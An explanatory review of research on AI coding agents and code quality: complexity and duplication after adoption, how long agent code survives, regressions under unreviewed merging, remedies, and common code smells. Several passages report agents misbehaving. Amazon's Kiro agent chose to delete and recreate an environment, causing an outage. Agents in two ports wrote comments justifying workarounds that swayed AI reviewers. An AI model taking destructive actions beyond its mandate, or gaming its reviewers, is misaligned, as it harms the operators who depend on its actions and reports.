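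Noise is probably not the whole explanation. The reported standard error gives a 95% range of roughly −23% to +20% for complexity, which excludes 42%. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method adjusts only for what a project looked like before adoption, while the other two also adjust for later changes, such as new contributors. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results and write that experts disagree on when such adjustments help.

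In repositories where the people who had edited Cursor's configuration made at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more than in the full sample. This supports the main result, since we would expect a larger rise in these repositories if Cursor caused it.

### More code or worse code?

As a project's code grows, it usually gets more warnings, even if the code is as good as before. To separate growth from quality, He and colleagues ran a second analysis of how size, quality and speed affect one another from month to month. Fast work can make code more complex, and complex code can slow down work, so the analysis uses values from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of each change that current events could not have caused.

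Codebase size mattered most. A codebase that was 10% larger had about 8% more warnings and 8% more complexity. After accounting for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Cursor therefore seems to have increased warnings mainly by helping people write more code. The split between the effect of size and Cursor's other effects is not exact, because the first analysis also adjusted for codebase size and still found much larger increases.

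He et al. estimate that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings reduces them by 50.3%. The coefficients they report imply smaller reductions of about 39% and 33%, respectively. Either way, there could be a cycle in which fast work leaves behind code that slows the next change.

He and colleagues doubt that this cycle alone explains why the speed gain disappeared. In the same analysis, Cursor increased lines added by 184%. To cancel that out, complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%. Complexity actually rose by 42%, which by their coefficients would reduce lines added by only about 22%.

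Their other explanation is that many developers stopped using Cursor. A configuration file shows that somebody tried the tool, but not that they kept using it. Developers may have started with tasks that suited the AI, become frustrated when it did poorly on harder ones, and gone back to their old way of working. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when people were still editing Cursor's configuration, which fits this explanation, although developers may also be more likely to edit the configuration when they are busy.

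If many developers did stop using agents, the lost speed is weak evidence about projects that use them continuously. The added complexity would remain either way, because code stays in a project after its developers change tools.

### Newer agents show a similar pattern

The 806 projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so many early adopters started with a version that could edit several files but could not work through a task by itself.

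*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the study with agents that open their own pull requests, such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Most of the projects adopted an agent in the spring or summer of 2025. In 401 projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave any trace in the repository. Another 117 had already used an AI code editor.

| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
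|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Duplicated share of lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose by about as much as it had with Cursor. Projects new to AI were still adding far more lines than expected six months later, while those that already used an AI editor had only a short burst of extra activity. So speed does not always drop after two months, but complexity increased in both groups.

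The 43% figure is less reliable than the 35% figure. Two months before their first agent pull request, the projects that already had an AI editor had significantly higher complexity than the comparison group, so the agent can't have caused that part of the difference.

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same projects to find out whether written instructions for the AI, such as coding standards or an explanation of how the project works, made a difference. Among the projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them. Development sped up in both groups. The instructions may not have caused the smaller increase, because teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore treat the result as a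 hypothesis to test.

### Complexity did not spread to the architecture

A program can have tangled functions and still be well organised overall. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted an agent, most often Claude Code, with 77 similar projects that had not. It counted architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other. In a cyclic dependency, for example, the payment code and the order code need each other, so a developer can't easily change one without changing the other.

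In the six months after adopting coding agents, projects grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, but the number of architectural smells hardly changed (+1.1%, not significant). The extra code apparently did not damage the overall structure, though six months may be too short for such damage to appear.

The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because the code grew. If a project grows from 10,000 to 12,000 lines and still has the same 30 smells, its rate falls from 3 to 2.5 per thousand lines even though nobody has fixed any.

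The duplication results need similar care, because He et al. and Agarwal et al. measured the *share* of duplicated lines. If that share stays at 10% while a codebase grows from 50,000 to 60,000 lines, developers have 1,000 more duplicated lines to maintain. Their tool, SonarQube, also usually ignores copies shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens (the words and symbols of the code). An agent could paste the shop's short discount calculation into several files without SonarQube counting the copies as duplicates.

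### How long agents' code lasts

If agents write worse code, developers might have to replace it soon after merging it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* by tracking 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. Agents opened slightly more than half of the pull requests, and people opened the rest. For each line, the researchers recorded when somebody first changed or deleted it, up to the end of 2025.

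They summarised the comparison as a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the chance that a line which has lasted until now will change in the next short period, such as a day. The hazard ratio divides the hazard for agents' lines by the hazard for human lines:

```
hazard ratio = hazard for agents' lines / hazard for human lines
```

Rahman and colleagues found that agent-written lines change at 0.83 times the rate of human-written lines, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 0.93. If 100 out of 10,000 remaining human lines change on a certain day, about 83 out of 10,000 remaining agent lines would change. They compared lines within the same repository, because busy projects rewrite everything faster, and adjusted for the size of the pull request.

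The 0.83 figure gives every pull request the same weight, however many lines it contains, because a single formatting job can make human code look very short-lived when every line counts equally. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of human code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does.

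The real data had the same problem. One pull request contributed 41.6% of all the lines from Devin. When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with a range of 0.69 to 1.20. This is not significant, since agents' lines could last somewhat longer or shorter than human ones. Weighting pull requests equally is better for judging a typical change, while weighting lines equally is better for judging the total amount of code that somebody has to rework. Neither method shows that developers change agents' code sooner than human code.

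The evidence that agents' code lasts longer than people's is weaker. There was no difference in the first two weeks (hazard ratio 1.01). The gap appeared later, and it may partly reflect when people merged the code. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 9 April for human ones. When Rahman and colleagues compared these four agents' code only with human code from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio was 0.96, with a wide range of 0.74 to 1.24.

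The agents also differed from one another:

| Agent | Pull requests | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 491 | 0.69 | 0.57–0.84 |
| GitHub Copilot | 489 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.94 |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 | 0.82–1.11 |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 | 0.81–3.41 |
| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 | 0.91–3.60 |

The favourable result comes from Codex and Copilot. Developers may have changed code from Cursor and Claude Code sooner than human code, but there were too few pull requests from those two agents to tell. The study is therefore hard to compare directly with He and colleagues' results, which are about Cursor.

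A line can also last a long time because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of this in commit messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines, but the difference was not significant. They classified the commits by keywords in the messages, which is only moderately accurate. Other researchers have found results less favourable to agents. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 3.68% of agents' pull requests were fixed by a later pull request within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's.

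### GitClear's figures for rewritten code

The worry that AI-written code is short-lived comes partly from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. In a report on code changes from 2020 to 2023, GitClear (2024) defined *churn* as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. It predicted that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level.

GitClear has since collected data on how much individual developers use AI. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), written by GitClear's chief executive, compares developers in commercial teams between September and December 2025. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer working for one week). On average, developers who didn't use AI churned 9 lines a week, regular AI users churned 87, and the heaviest users churned 173.

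Harding calculates that regular AI users churned 9.4 times as much code as non-users, but they also produced 4.2 times as much work. Relative to their output, they churned about 2.2 times as much. AI may not have caused even this smaller difference. Harding points out that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at fast-moving startups. GitClear found that regular users' output had risen by only 25% from a year earlier, so most of the fourfold difference in output probably came from who they were and where they worked. The same factors may have inflated the churn figures.

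Rahman and colleagues found nothing like this gap, possibly because they only counted changes made after the merge. Within two weeks of a merge, developers had changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents. Harding suggests that senior developers rework the AI's first drafts heavily before they open a pull request, which would produce high churn in GitClear's data but stable code after the merge. If so, the stability depends on this reworking, which vibe coders don't do.

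GitClear's newer figures cover codebases in general. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose by 81%, and moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, fell by 70%. Harding told LeadDev that churn had risen "only somewhat", which sounds like much less than the doubling GitClear once predicted.

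These trends have no comparison group, and only about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted, so other changes in the industry could have contributed. GitClear also has a commercial interest in convincing companies to measure such problems. Its duplication figure may still be compatible with the SonarQube results, because GitClear counts copies of as few as five lines.

### A planned test on the same tasks

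In all of these studies, agents and people mostly worked on different tasks. An agent's code may last longer because the agent got easier tasks, or look more complex because it got harder ones. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to avoid this problem by giving agents tasks that people have already completed. The paper is a registered report, which describes a study's methods before there are any results, so its title is not a finding.

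The plan starts from a dataset of 450 established open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with about 628,000 issues (reported bugs and requested changes). For each issue they use, Coppola and colleagues will:

1. find the commit in which a person resolved the issue, using only commits from before 2021 so that AI is unlikely to have written them;
2. restore the project to its state just before that commit;
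3. give an agent the description of the issue and the old code, but not the project's history or the human solution;
4. run the same analysis tools on the human and AI versions.

They plan to test three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, and will probably use only a sample of the issues because of the cost. They want to know whether agents change the right part of the program, whether agents add more technical debt than people do, and whether that debt would grow faster over a series of releases. They expect the agents to do worse.

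The design should give a fairer comparison of individual changes, but it is less suited to measuring long-term decline, because the agent never builds on its own earlier code. Coppola and colleagues plan to estimate the long-term effect by adding up the differences between the human and AI versions of each change, which they call a first-order approximation. The models' training data may also include some of the human solutions, because the projects are public.

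### How code can survive while a project gets worse

Rahman and colleagues' results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because a codebase can become more complex without anyone changing its existing lines. If the online shop's agent adds each new discount code as another `if` in the price function, complexity rises with every request, but all the old lines remain, so the code would get a perfect score in a survival study.

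If a careful developer then replaced the `if` lines with a list of codes, the program would become simpler, but the agent's code would look short-lived. Code can therefore last because it is good or because nobody is cleaning it up. GitClear's data give some reason to suspect the second explanation, at least for older code. In the report that LeadDev describes, changes that removed or updated code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023.

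None of these studies separates projects that merge agents' changes automatically from projects where somebody reads them first. Rahman and colleagues describe their sample as code that had passed review, and they only included established projects with at least two contributors. But a merged pull request does not prove that anyone read the change, as Duma and colleagues' count of unreviewed pull requests shows. The study by He and colleagues did not measure review. At least a quarter of its projects had no more than one contributor, so there may have been nobody else to check the code, although the sole contributor may have read every line.

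Without human review, the results could well be worse, because nobody would reject bad changes or tidy up the agent's drafts. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare projects that turn on auto-merge for agents with similar projects that keep a human reviewer.

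## Why does unreviewed code decline within weeks, and what slows it?

Without review, nobody stops a coding agent from adding code wherever is quickest, and the next session builds on that code. Researchers have measured some of the effects, such as larger functions and more duplication, but most explanations come from engineers' observations. Decline within weeks is plausible for a project that merges dozens of changes a day, although there is little evidence for that timescale. The best-documented large projects that went well had an existing program to test against and an engineer who watched the work closely.

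### Where the decline comes from

A coding agent usually starts each session with no memory of the previous one. If the shop's owner decides in March that all prices include tax, an agent working on invoices in April will know this only if it finds the rule in the code or a document. An OpenAI team that has Codex write all of its code ran into this problem. The engineer Ryan Lopopolo explains in *Harness engineering* (2026) that a decision people made in a chat thread effectively doesn't exist for the agent. Lost memory may explain part of the decline in *SlopCodeBench*, where agents started every checkpoint without the earlier conversation, but it is unclear how much.

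Patching a function is also easier than redesigning it. Adding another `if` to the shop's price function changes one place, while replacing the function with a list of codes means changing every page that calls it, and any of those pages could break. This difference in effort probably contributes to the oversized functions in *SlopCodeBench*. Asking for tidier code helped, so lack of skill can't be the whole reason.

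In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes a similar habit in agents that were translating Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. The agents left workarounds in the code and added suspiciously long comments to justify them. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the habit stopped within a few hours.

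Agents also imitate the code around them. If three of the shop's pages each have their own discount calculation, an agent adding a fourth page will probably give it one too. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied even poor patterns from the existing code, but gives no counts. Imitation could also explain why Claude Opus did better when it started from human code than from an empty folder, although those results come from two benchmarks with different tasks.

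Duplication is well measured, but its cause is uncertain. The usual explanation is that an agent searches for a helper function, doesn't find it and writes another. That is likely in a large codebase, where an agent reads only a small part of the code, but it can't explain every case. The programs in *SlopCodeBench* were small enough to read in full, and duplication still nearly doubled. Copying may be the safer choice for an agent with one task to finish, because a pasted calculation can't break the pages that use the original. Sometimes rewriting a helper is deliberate. Lopopolo's team had Codex write its own version of a small public library so that the code would fit the team's monitoring tools and behave exactly as the product needed.

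Tests don't catch much of this, because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* describes a 576,000-line AI-written replacement for the database SQLite that passed all its tests. None of those tests required it to be fast, and it was about 20,000 times slower than SQLite at looking up rows by their ID, one of the simplest things a database does. Looking up 100 rows took 1,815 milliseconds, compared with 0.09 for SQLite.

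Finally, changes arrive faster than people can read them. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher complains of pull requests that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. At that rate, reviewing 30 pull requests would take almost four people a full day. Brekelmans reports in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026 into the code behind Copilot Cowork, an AI assistant for office work. If they had spent an eight-hour day only on reviewing, each engineer would have had about 135 pull requests to read and three and a half minutes for each one.

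### How small risks add up

A change that is almost certainly fine can still be part of a risky routine. As an illustration, suppose a project merges 30 changes a day, and each has a 1% chance of hiding a regression that the automated checks miss. After three weeks:

```
merges               = 30 × 21      = 630
expected regressions = 630 × 0.01   = 6.3
chance of none       = (1 − 0.01)^630 ≈ 0.2%
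```

Making each change safer helps, but less than one might expect:

| Risk per merge | Expected regressions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 53% |

These risks are invented, because nobody knows the real figure for a typical project. The 1% may not be pessimistic. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, though not every fix is for a regression. Thirty merges a day is realistic for a team of about nine engineers, at the average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day that Lopopolo reports.

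The calculated chance of no regressions is also correct only if the changes fail independently. Faults probably cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil several changes in a row. If regressions always came in groups of six, the expected number would still be 6.3, but they would occur on fewer occasions, and the chance of none would be about 35%.

The calculation leaves out how long a regression goes unfixed. Six regressions do little harm if somebody fixes them within an hour, but if nobody notices them, later changes may depend on the broken behaviour and make it harder to fix.

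### What engineers have reported

The most detailed account of largely unreviewed agent code comes from Lopopolo's team, which started with an empty repository in late August 2025. By February 2026 the repository had about a million lines of code, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. The team grew from three engineers to seven. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that with agents this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces less.

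The code still got messier. For a while, the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, cleaning up what it called "AI slop", and that wasn't enough. Lopopolo doesn't report how complex or buggy the code became, but OpenAI sells Codex, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Other engineers describe programs that grew larger than their purpose required. In January 2026, Ronacher criticised Beads, a tool that tracks tasks for agents. It had 240,000 lines of code, mostly to manage text files, and users found it almost impossible to uninstall. He had also been drawn into working this way, and spent two months having agents build tools that often went unused or didn't work as expected.

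Ronacher's colleague Mario Zechner, who created Pi, the software that runs the popular OpenClaw agent, told the Wall Street Journal that startups can vibe code a new program quickly, but that agents become much less useful once it reaches a certain size and complexity (Mims, *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, 2026). He also called Claude Code one of the most broken programs he had ever used, and blamed its flickering display and heavy memory use on AI-written code. Anthropic's Catherine Wu replied that the display flickered because a fast-moving team had put new features first, and that the team had largely fixed it. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and Zechner's own product competes with Claude Code.

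In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) reported more faults in March. On Anthropic's Claude website, the text box cleared itself about a second after the page appeared, so users lost the first words they typed. This happened on every visit, and the fault was gone three days after Orosz complained publicly. Claude was writing around 80% of Anthropic's code by then, but Orosz only assumed it had written this part. The creator of the coding agent OpenCode and the chief technology officer of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, both described agents making code harder to maintain.

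An internal Amazon note, which the Financial Times obtained and Orosz quotes, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors in a series of outages at the company's retail business. Amazon's cloud division had a separate 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". That interruption came from a failure to limit what the agent could do, not from code getting worse over time.

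### Is it really a matter of weeks?

The evidence that unreviewed code declines within weeks is thin. The speed gains from Cursor faded within two months, but probably not only because the code got worse. Lopopolo says only that the Friday cleanups began within the first five months.

Some projects went wrong faster. Cursor's engineers had agents build a web browser, in runs that lasted up to about a week without interruption. The browser had more than a million lines of code and could display real websites, but a maintainer of the browser engine Servo called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" (Buntz, 2026, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*). In another project, the developer Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. The first month's code was readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left some out. Trying to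 save it took longer than starting again would have, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild Call of Duty*.

Both cases show that agents can produce a lot of bad code in a few weeks if nothing reliably tests it. They don't really show decline, because there is no sign that the code was good at the start.

Changes are a better measure of this decline than weeks. In *SlopCodeBench*, code usually got worse over three to eight additions, each a whole feature and so larger than many pull requests. A hobbyist adding one feature a week would take about two months to add eight, while a team running agents around the clock could add them in a day. "A few weeks" is therefore a fair guess for a busy project without review, but not a general rule.

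### Rewrites that held up

Two of the largest agent-written projects of 2026 went much better. Both were *ports*, which translate an existing program into another programming language, in these cases Rust.

Sumner ported Bun in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and the port added about a million lines in total. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The process had several safeguards:

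1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had agents write a guide for the rest to follow.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial before they started on all 1,448.
3. For every change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
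4. Bun's existing tests then checked the result. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked with the new version too, and they made over a million individual checks.
5. When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. Sumner had also read much but not all of the code alongside the original.

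By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. One occurred because Zig always runs the code inside an `assert` check, but Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from the version that users get. One of these checks updated the list of files that the browser should reload, so reloading worked for Bun's developers but sometimes failed for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of one of its models, so this is not an independent assessment.

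GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust over about 14.5 weeks, while the team kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, replaced the old program piece by piece in 128 pull requests. Existing tests of the whole program ran against each new piece, and other engineers helped with reviews, as Downie explains in *Making the migration affordable* (2026). But no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

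So both projects relied on a person who watched for recurring mistakes and a large set of tests from before the port, rather than on somebody reading everything. Those tests mattered because they recorded years of decisions about how the program should behave. The software engineer Julien Danjou makes this point about a smaller port in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*. A port keeps the tests for odd cases that users have reported, which a rewrite from scratch throws away.

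An old program only helps if somebody compares the new one with it. The slow database also had an original, SQLite, and one simple speed comparison between the two exposed the fault. Heumann's project recovered once a script began comparing each function with the original game byte by byte. In the end, 83% of the functions matched.

Ports are also easier than most software work in that people have already made the design decisions. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's old structure. The owner of the online shop has no earlier version to compare the new one with, and each request changes what the right behaviour is. The two ports therefore don't show that agents can extend a program for years without making it worse.

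### Instruction files

Many teams try to make up for an agent's lack of memory with an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. It might explain how to run the tests, or require all pages to use the same discount function.

The evidence on whether instruction files such as AGENTS.md help is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real programming tasks with and without these files. The files tended to reduce the share of tasks that agents solved and raised costs by more than 20%. Agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore more files and run more tests. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that people should keep instruction files minimal.

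Other results are more favourable. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity rose less in projects with instruction files, though the files may not be the cause. Microsoft's .NET team used GitHub's Copilot agent for ten months on one of the company's most complex open-source codebases. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team added proper setup instructions, according to a summary on daily.dev. Better models, or the team learning which tasks to assign, may explain some of the improvement.

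These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether agents finished single tasks. A rule about reusing the discount function wouldn't help an agent finish its task, but it could prevent a fourth copy of the calculation.

The length of the instructions seems to matter too. Lopopolo's team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it left less room for the task and its rules soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and uses automated checks to keep those documents current.

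### Running the right tests

An agent can also break something because it fails to identify which tests to run. In a large project, running all of them may take hours, so the agent might test the new discount feature but not the gift card feature that depends on the same function.

*TDAD* (2026), short for "test-driven agentic development", presents a tool for this problem. The tool maps which functions in the code call each other and which tests use them. When the agent plans to change the price function, it gets a list of the tests the change is most likely to affect, including the gift card test. In an experiment with 100 tasks and a fairly small model, the rate at which existing tests broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%.

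Telling the model to write tests first, without giving it the list, made things worse, raising the rate to 9.94%. Specifying what to check was apparently more useful than giving advice on how to work.

This remedy takes little effort, but the experiment covered only single tasks, and stronger models may already find the right tests without help. A project whose CI runs every test before each merge would catch the same regressions without the tool, but later. The tool also can select only tests that already exist.

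### Regular cleanup and smaller changes

When Friday cleanups stopped being enough, Lopopolo's team wrote down rules for good code, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Agents now regularly search the codebase for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. The team says it can review most of these in under a minute and merge them automatically. It also turned some of the rules into lint checks.

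Agents are at least well suited to cleanup. In the .NET project, cleanup and removal tasks had the highest success rate of any type, 84.7%, compared with 54.5% for performance work. But OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the design will hold up over several years. Each cleanup is also another merge that can break something, so it adds to the 630 in the calculation above.

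The case for smaller changes is mostly practical. Danjou, who can't write Rust, ported a command-line tool in more than forty pull requests, with one command in each, so it was clear which change to undo if a command stopped working. Splitting up a change doesn't make the code safer, though. The Bun port went well even though Sumner merged a million lines at once, and GitHub's 128 pull requests were also large, averaging more than 6,000 lines of Rust each. Good tests seem to have mattered more than size in these cases. Small changes probably help most when somebody reads them.

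### Requiring approval

The most direct remedy is to require a person to approve each change. After its outages, Amazon's retail business told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change, according to the note that Orosz quotes. No public figures show whether this reduced outages.

The .NET project gives some idea of how much code reviewers keep out. Its agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months, and maintainers merged 535. Some of the other 343 were probably still open or had failed their tests, but auto-merge would have merged any that passed. However, reviewing replaced writing code as the slowest part of the work.

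AI reviewers are faster, but they miss many bugs. GitHub tested them on 219 changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. The best single model found 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models together found 66.2%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). If a reviewer caught regressions at the two-model rate, the expected number in the earlier example would fall from 6.3 to 2.1, and the chance of having no regressions would rise from 0.2% to 12%.

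AI reviewers can also be too easy to persuade. In Heumann's project, the reviewing agent accepted bad code partly because the other agents had written comments that justified it. Removing all the comments "helped a lot". Sumner dealt with the same risk by hiding the first agent's reasoning from the reviewers.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team uses automated checks and AI reviewers to examine every change, while engineers concentrate on the riskier changes and on cases where the reviewers disagree. This lets the team merge 1,211 changes in a day, but it only works if they can tell in advance which changes are risky. The discount code in the online shop, for example, would probably look harmless even if it stopped gift cards from working.

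## Which code smells do agents produce repeatedly?

In real projects, AI-written changes most often add error handlers that hide failures, unused variables and parameters, and references to undefined names. Agents also duplicate logic already in the codebase and guard against problems that can't occur, and ordinary linters rarely detect either smell. People produce most of these smells too, and it is not clear that agents produce more of them overall.

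### What AI-written changes add to a codebase

The largest count comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,600 AI-authored commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Each commit had an explicit trace of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in its history, such as an agent's account name or a line naming the AI as co-author. For every commit, Liu and colleagues:

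1. ran linters (Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript) and the security scanner Semgrep on each changed file as it was before the commit;
2. ran the same tools on the file as it was after the commit;
3. ignored findings that had only moved to another line, and counted a new finding only if it was on a line the commit had changed;
4. checked whether each new issue was still there in the latest version of the repository.

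The paper found 484,366 new issues, of which 89.3% were code smells. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, depending on the assistant. An earlier version gave higher rates, from 17.3% to 28.7%, for nearly the same set of commits.

That earlier version also lists the most frequent rules:

| Rule | Type | Issues | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exception handling | Code smell | 41,723 | 8.6% |
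| Unused variable or parameter (JavaScript/TypeScript) | Code smell | 28,718 | 5.9% |
| Unused argument (Python) | Code smell | 24,444 | 5.0% |
| Undefined variable or reference | Runtime bug | 23,091 | 4.8% |
| Shadowed outer variable | Code smell | 20,251 | 4.2% |
| Access to protected member | Code smell | 19,835 | 4.1% |

A variable "shadows" another when it reuses the name of one outside the function, which makes the two easy to confuse. A "protected member" is a part of a class that its programmer has marked as internal. These six rules cover only about a third of all issues, and the rest are spread over many other rules. The most common security findings were risky ways of starting other programs (4,334) and handlers that catch an error and do nothing (4,040).

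In the current version, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were still present at the end. The earlier version, where the overall figure was 24.2%, breaks survival down by type:

| Type | Share of new issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 89.1% | 22.7% |
| Runtime bugs | 5.8% | 30.3% |
| Security issues | 5.1% | 41.1% |

Security issues last longest, but some of them are not faults. One of the five most common security rules flags any file that imports Python's standard module for starting other programs, and developers have little reason to change that. The measured survival rates may also be slightly too low, because an issue counts as gone if somebody deleted the whole file.

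In the earlier version, AI-authored commits removed 449,984 code smells and added 431,850, a small net improvement. They added nearly twice as many security issues as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, so none of these rates shows that AI writes worse code than people. They left one out because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which means supposedly human commits might contain AI-written code.

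### Copied logic

The eight smells below recur in such studies or in developers' accounts, and they often appear together. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) sorts faults into five categories and reports more than one inefficiency in 33.54% of its code sample.

When an agent duplicates a calculation, the copy doesn't have to look like the original:

```python
# basket.py
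total = subtotal * 0.9 if code == "SPRING" else subtotal

# invoice.py
amount = net - net / 10 if voucher == "SPRING" else net
```

Both lines take 10% off, so both must change if the discount does. A copy detector that compares text would miss this pair, but a search for a value from the business rule, such as `"SPRING"`, would find both lines.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such rewritten copies. They used a model trained on code to convert each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that behave similarly. For each pull request, they recorded how closely any new function resembled an existing one. The average similarity was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The agents' average is 1.87 times as high, but this doesn't mean they copied 1.87 times as much code. All 617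 pull requests came from a single project, crewAI.

### Functions that keep growing

```python
def final_price(total, code, is_returning, is_expired):
    if code == "SPRING" and not is_expired:
        return total * 0.9
    elif code == "WELCOME" and not is_returning:
        return total - 5
    # ...and another branch for every later request
```

Each branch adds a path to test. A linter can enforce a maximum complexity, and CI can report any function whose complexity increases.

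Agents don't usually write long functions at the first attempt. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. In Python, the human functions averaged 12.8 lines and the AI functions 6.6. The oversized functions in *SlopCodeBench* grew as agents repeatedly extended them, so a reviewer who checks only new functions will miss them.

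Excessive complexity is also common in merged code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects and found 157 cases, making it the second most common smell after repeated text values, with 212. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer's account of working with GPT 5.5 and 5.6, describes files of over 10,000 lines that the agent did not split unprompted and functions with 10 to 20 arguments. In one session, the agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to simplify them.

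### Error handling that hides failures

Claude Code added this code to ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. Liu and colleagues use it as an example of the most frequent rule in their data:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, Python raises an exception, which would normally stop the program or reach code that handles the problem. Here, `except: pass` catches every exception and does nothing, so the program continues without the data and nobody learns why it is missing. The project fixed the code within hours.

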